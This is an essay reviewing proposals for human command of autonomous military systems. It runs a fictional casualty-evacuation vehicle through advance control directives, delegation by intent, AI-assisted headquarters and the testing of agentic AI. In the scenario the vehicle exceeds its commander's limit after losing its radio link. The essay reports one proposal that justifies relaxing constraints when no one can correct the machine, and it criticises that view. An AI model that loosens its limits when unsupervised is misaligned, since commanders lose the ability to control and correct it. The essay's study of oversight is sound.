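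The directive would describe the machine, the conditions in which it works and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, the safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine and what the machine must log. It would make the manufacturer responsible for functions it designed and the commander responsible for behaviour she authorised. Each country would settle the details. Devitt offers a method and does not recommend any particular weapon or limit.

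For the casualty mission, part of a directive might look like this. The entries and figures are invented.

| Situation, with no radio link | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|
| Track blocked, casualty stable | Take a detour of up to five minutes, under cover |
| Track blocked, casualty getting worse | Take the fastest way round, even over open ground |
| No way round within the limit | Return to the last place that had a link, and report |
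| Anything else | Stop under cover and keep trying to report |

Under this directive, the vehicle would have had full authority to take the detour, and the person who signed the directive would answer for it. Nobody would have needed to approve the detour afterwards.

The last row covers everything the planners did not foresee. Devitt writes that the system cannot reconsider the agreement or deviate from the actions it authorises, so the system needs a default action for such cases. Stopping is fairly safe for a vehicle carrying supplies but may kill a wounded soldier on board, so choosing the default is itself a serious decision.

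The list also grows quickly. If the planners distinguish a stable casualty from a worsening one, enemies nearby from none, a working link from a lost one, and between a short detour, a long detour and no detour, they have 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 situations to consider. Distinguishing day from night doubles that to 48. Many of these situations can share an answer, but somebody has to check that the shared answer suits each one.

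Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have a mixed record. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is much evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients cannot foresee their circumstances. Devitt expects machines to be easier to plan for, since an army can restrict what they do. But the enemy is trying to create situations that the planners did not foresee. The analogy is also weak because patients decide what will happen to their own bodies, while a commander who signs a directive mostly decides what will happen to other people.

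According to Devitt, moral responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. Someone given only the facts that suit a particular agenda has not freely agreed to anything. An officer who signs for a system therefore needs to know it in detail, including its reasoning and the conditions under which it halts. More senior commanders need a summary of the main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they should generally accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.

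In the casualty mission, an officer at headquarters might have signed the directive months earlier, while the commander under fire only decided to use the vehicle. If five minutes proves too long and the casualty dies, the officer who chose that figure seems more responsible than the commander who relied on it. If the commander knew that the bleeding was getting worse and sent the vehicle under a directive meant for stable casualties, she is mostly responsible. Devitt considers whether the planning team should be collectively responsible, but thinks specific people must answer for acts of war.

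### Command without constant supervision

Hepworth and colleagues want the commander to delegate to machines by stating her intent instead of giving them a long list of authorised actions. Under this approach, which they call "meaningful human command", a machine acts on its own within the commander's intent and limits that the army has tested and certified. They propose it to replace "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight by a person who can intervene.

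They argue against relying on constant supervision for three reasons. It needs a continuous radio link, which the enemy can jam or exploit. It slows the machine to human speed, so the army loses much of what it hoped to gain from autonomy. It also fits poorly with how armies assign responsibility, since a battalion commander answers for her companies without watching every soldier.

The casualty mission supports the argument about speed. Suppose the vehicle can contact the commander, but she is under fire and takes three minutes to reply. Waiting for her permission would take longer than the whole detour. A rule that made the vehicle wait would preserve her authority but delay help for the casualty.

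These are good arguments against watching a machine every second, but few supporters of meaningful human control demand that. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that control need not mean remote steering. Schraagen argues that limits set in advance can make human control meaningful. On that view, much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command is a form of control, and the disagreement is mostly about when a person must be able to step in.

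The fictional mission also fits poorly with their proposal for delegation within limits, because the vehicle breaks the limit that its commander set. They explain that losing the link justified more freedom, including relaxing constraints that stood in the way of the mission. That may be reasonable for 48 seconds with a stable casualty, but as a general rule it gives a machine the most freedom when nobody can correct it. An enemy could then loosen a machine's limits by jamming its link. In the Finnish proposal for permission zones, by contrast, only a human operator could lift the ban on attacks near friendly troops.

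A commander could avoid much of this problem by saying which limits are firm. She might tell the vehicle that it may exceed the time limit if it cannot reach her, but must never cross the road to the north. The vehicle would still make some decisions without her, and she would know beforehand which instructions it might not follow.

Her later approval does not settle who is responsible either. Suppose the vehicle hits a mine on the detour before the message arrives. Hepworth and colleagues argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. They also want accountability to rest on the unit as a whole and its established rules instead of on one person's direct control. In this case the chain includes the commander, the officers who certified the vehicle and the engineers who let it relax a limit. An investigator would still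 have to decide which of them made the mistake, and Devitt's directive would help more with that because it assigns responsibilities beforehand.

Hepworth and colleagues also envisage machines giving orders to other machines, which would lengthen the chain. The vehicle might send a small drone to scout the way round, and the drone might miss the mine. The commander would then answer for a search that she did not order and may not have known about.

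### Orders from a staff of people and software

The order to the vehicle could itself come partly from software. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe how AI could change the headquarters that plan and issue orders. They expect software to produce many possible plans quickly and to do some tasks, such as preparing orders, with little human oversight. They expect headquarters to need fewer people, who would still make critical decisions and assessments that require judgement.

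Madison and colleagues look for human control in procedures that armies already use. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain how they will carry out the mission, including the route and the risks, and the commander corrects them. Military lawyers review the rules of engagement. Madison and colleagues describe the commander's resulting control as acceptable but not absolute. Their examples of failure include an American aircraft that attacked US Marines at Nasiriyah in 2003 and the American bombing of a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which killed 42 people. People made the decisions in both cases, so imperfect control over a machine is not necessarily worse than current practice.

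They do not discuss a vehicle that loses its link, but a back brief could have exposed the gap in the commander's order. The fictional vehicle does give one, confirming the route and the main constraints. If she had also taken a few seconds to ask what it would do if the track was blocked and it could not reach her, she would have learned that it planned to carry on. However, a machine can give the right answer and then behave differently, so somebody needs to check the answer beforehand by blocking the track in a simulation or on a training area.

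Madison and colleagues treat preparing orders as work that software could largely take over. That seems risky if commanders are to control machines mainly through the wording of orders. A program that drafts "notify me" instead of "wait for my approval" has changed who holds authority, and a busy commander may not notice. Drafting may be routine when a human subordinate will read the order and ask about anything unclear, but it matters much more when the reader is another program.

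### How faster networks can draw decisions upward

Hepworth and colleagues think armies are moving decisions down to junior commanders because no central headquarters can handle so much data. But the Australian officers worry about generals who follow single platoons on live video, which suggests that decisions may instead move up to senior commanders. The network that carries the video could also send the vehicle's request for a detour to everyone above its commander.

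The systems that Madison and colleagues describe would probably strengthen this temptation. They want headquarters at different levels to share one continuously updated picture of the battle, and small staffs to make more decisions in less time. They see smaller staffs as an advantage because it is easier to trace who decided what, though fewer people would then hold the authority.

Michael's account of risk suggests another reason why decisions may move up the chain of command. If machines replace soldiers at the front, fewer of a commander's own troops are at risk, and the remaining risks are more often political, such as killing civilians or escalating the war. Michael expects these political risks to dominate discussions of risk. Senior officers and politicians usually want to make such decisions themselves, so junior officers may have less authority when they use weapons that reduce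 the danger to troops.

In the casualty mission, a brigade headquarters might see the request, look at the enemy's positions and tell the vehicle to wait. The brigade might be right, because it knows about a patrol that the commander has not seen. But if it has approved every detour for the past six months, the commander will have had little practice at making that decision when jamming leaves it to her. An army that wants junior officers to take over when the network fails therefore has to let them make these decisions while the network is working.

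### A person at the point of engagement

Suppose the vehicle now carries a machine gun for protection but still has no link, and two armed men are standing where the tree was. They may be enemy soldiers or local people guarding a farm.

Michael describes longer tethers and also gives reasons for keeping a person close to a weapon. People can interpret an unfamiliar situation, while a machine may give a precise answer that is completely wrong. A person nearby can also pass on what the commander wants when her guidance is hard to program. Michael also cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's moral argument that people who leave such decisions to algorithms become weaker moral agents. Many of the Australian and Estonian officers interviewed also wanted people to keep the decision to kill.

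Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with the ability to intervene and switch them off in time, and a ban on those that target people. Madison and colleagues cite the committee's view that a decision to use force should involve human intent and not be reduced to an algorithm. This argument would apply even if the machine made no mistakes.

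Under such a rule, the gun would not fire until the link returned. This would save the men's lives if they are farmers, but if they are enemy soldiers, they may capture the vehicle and the casualty. The army could put a medic on board to see the men and decide whether to fire, but it used the vehicle to avoid sending another soldier along a dangerous route.

A directive signed beforehand could let the gun fire back if somebody shoots at the vehicle. Devitt would count that as a human decision, made by a person with time to think and expert advice. A supporter of judgement at the point of engagement would reply that the signer knew nothing about these two men. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two sides disagree about whether judgement has to concern the particular people at risk or can concern a type of situation. This matters less when the target is a missile than when it is a person,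 because nearly every fast object flying at a ship is a threat, while men with rifles may be there for many reasons.

The need for speed is an argument against requiring a human decision. Michael cites the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher, who expect operational pressure to lead the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting. If they are right, an army that wants a person to decide about the two men will have to accept that it will sometimes lose a vehicle, and perhaps suffer a casualty, as a result.

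### What a commander would need to know first

All of these arrangements depend on testing. Michael wants more testing for weapons on long tethers, Devitt's commander rehearses in simulation, and Hepworth and colleagues would delegate only to certified machines. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such tests can establish about agentic AI, which is software that pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, chooses its own tools and sources, and can remember earlier work. The paper draws on a review of 240 documented testing practices and on interviews with experts.

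They divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence and an argument that connects the two. For example, an army might claim that the casualty vehicle handles blocked tracks safely, and offer 30 successful trials as evidence. The argument has to explain why a commander can infer anything about tonight's mission from those trials. Richard and colleagues find that this argument is the weak point. They identify eight assumptions behind established tests, including that a system behaves repeatably and that its objectives stay the same, and conclude that agentic AI weakens all eight.

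For example, an agent with stored memories is no longer quite the system that the army tested, even if nobody has updated it. The army trained and certified the fictional vehicle in the months before the operation, but the vehicle reviews its own performance after each mission to improve its systems. By its tenth casualty, it may choose detours differently than it did when it passed the tests.

Even if nothing about the vehicle has changed, 30 successes in 30 independent trials show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 9.5 per cent (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trials are even weaker evidence about the mission if none of them combined a blocked track with a lost link.

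Richard and colleagues think that armies can still support narrower claims, once the methods for testing them mature. An army might show that a system works within a defined type of mission, that software stops it from crossing certain limits, or how much its behaviour varies from one run to the next. They also want testing to continue after the system enters service, with an expiry date for the evidence and a named owner for whatever remains uncertain. A commander deciding whether to accept responsibility for the casualty vehicle could turn this into a few questions:

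- Has the vehicle changed since the army tested it?
- Did the tests include a blocked track with no radio link?
- Which limits can its software never cross, and which may it relax?
- When do the test results expire, and who decides whether to keep using it after that?

If nobody can answer, it seems unfair to hold her solely responsible for behaviour she could not have foreseen. The officer who put the vehicle into service without those answers is at least as responsible. That officer could reply that some evidence comes only from use, as Richard and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, the army should tell the first commanders who use the vehicle that they are helping to test it.

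Richard and colleagues also say that agentic systems may be hard to supervise, a weakness they leave for later research. Operators may struggle to keep track of what the system is doing and may have less time to intervene. So even a commander with good answers to all four questions would not know whether she could catch an error in time.

### Official commitments since 2025

Governments have adopted parts of these arrangements, mostly as general commitments. Australia described its system of control for autonomous weapons in a 2019 paper for the United Nations, which Devitt summarises. The system begins with design and legal review, continues through testing and training, and requires government approval before deployment. Commanders then work within targeting permissions and rules of engagement, and the forces must keep an auditable record of decisions. An advance control directive could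 fit into this system without much new law.

According to Hepworth and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons had by 2025 replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the Geneva talks in March 2026, several states wanted to make the new wording binding. It allows for both a commander who sets limits and then loses contact and one who watches throughout.

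In the United States, the more visible change since mid-2026 is in software that advises commanders. In June the defence department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. Richard and colleagues report that the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and use. Because a person still chooses among the options, the system may never count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, whose revision was due by September. But the agents influence which options commanders see, so commanders need to know what the agents might have left out.

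A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own programmes for evaluating AI models, which made the promise of rigorous testing harder to rely on. The failures concerned cyber capabilities rather than military command, but Richard and colleagues take them as a sign that even the developers of the most advanced models cannot yet evaluate those models reliably. An army that builds its agents on such models, and the commander who signs for those agents, face the same uncertainty.
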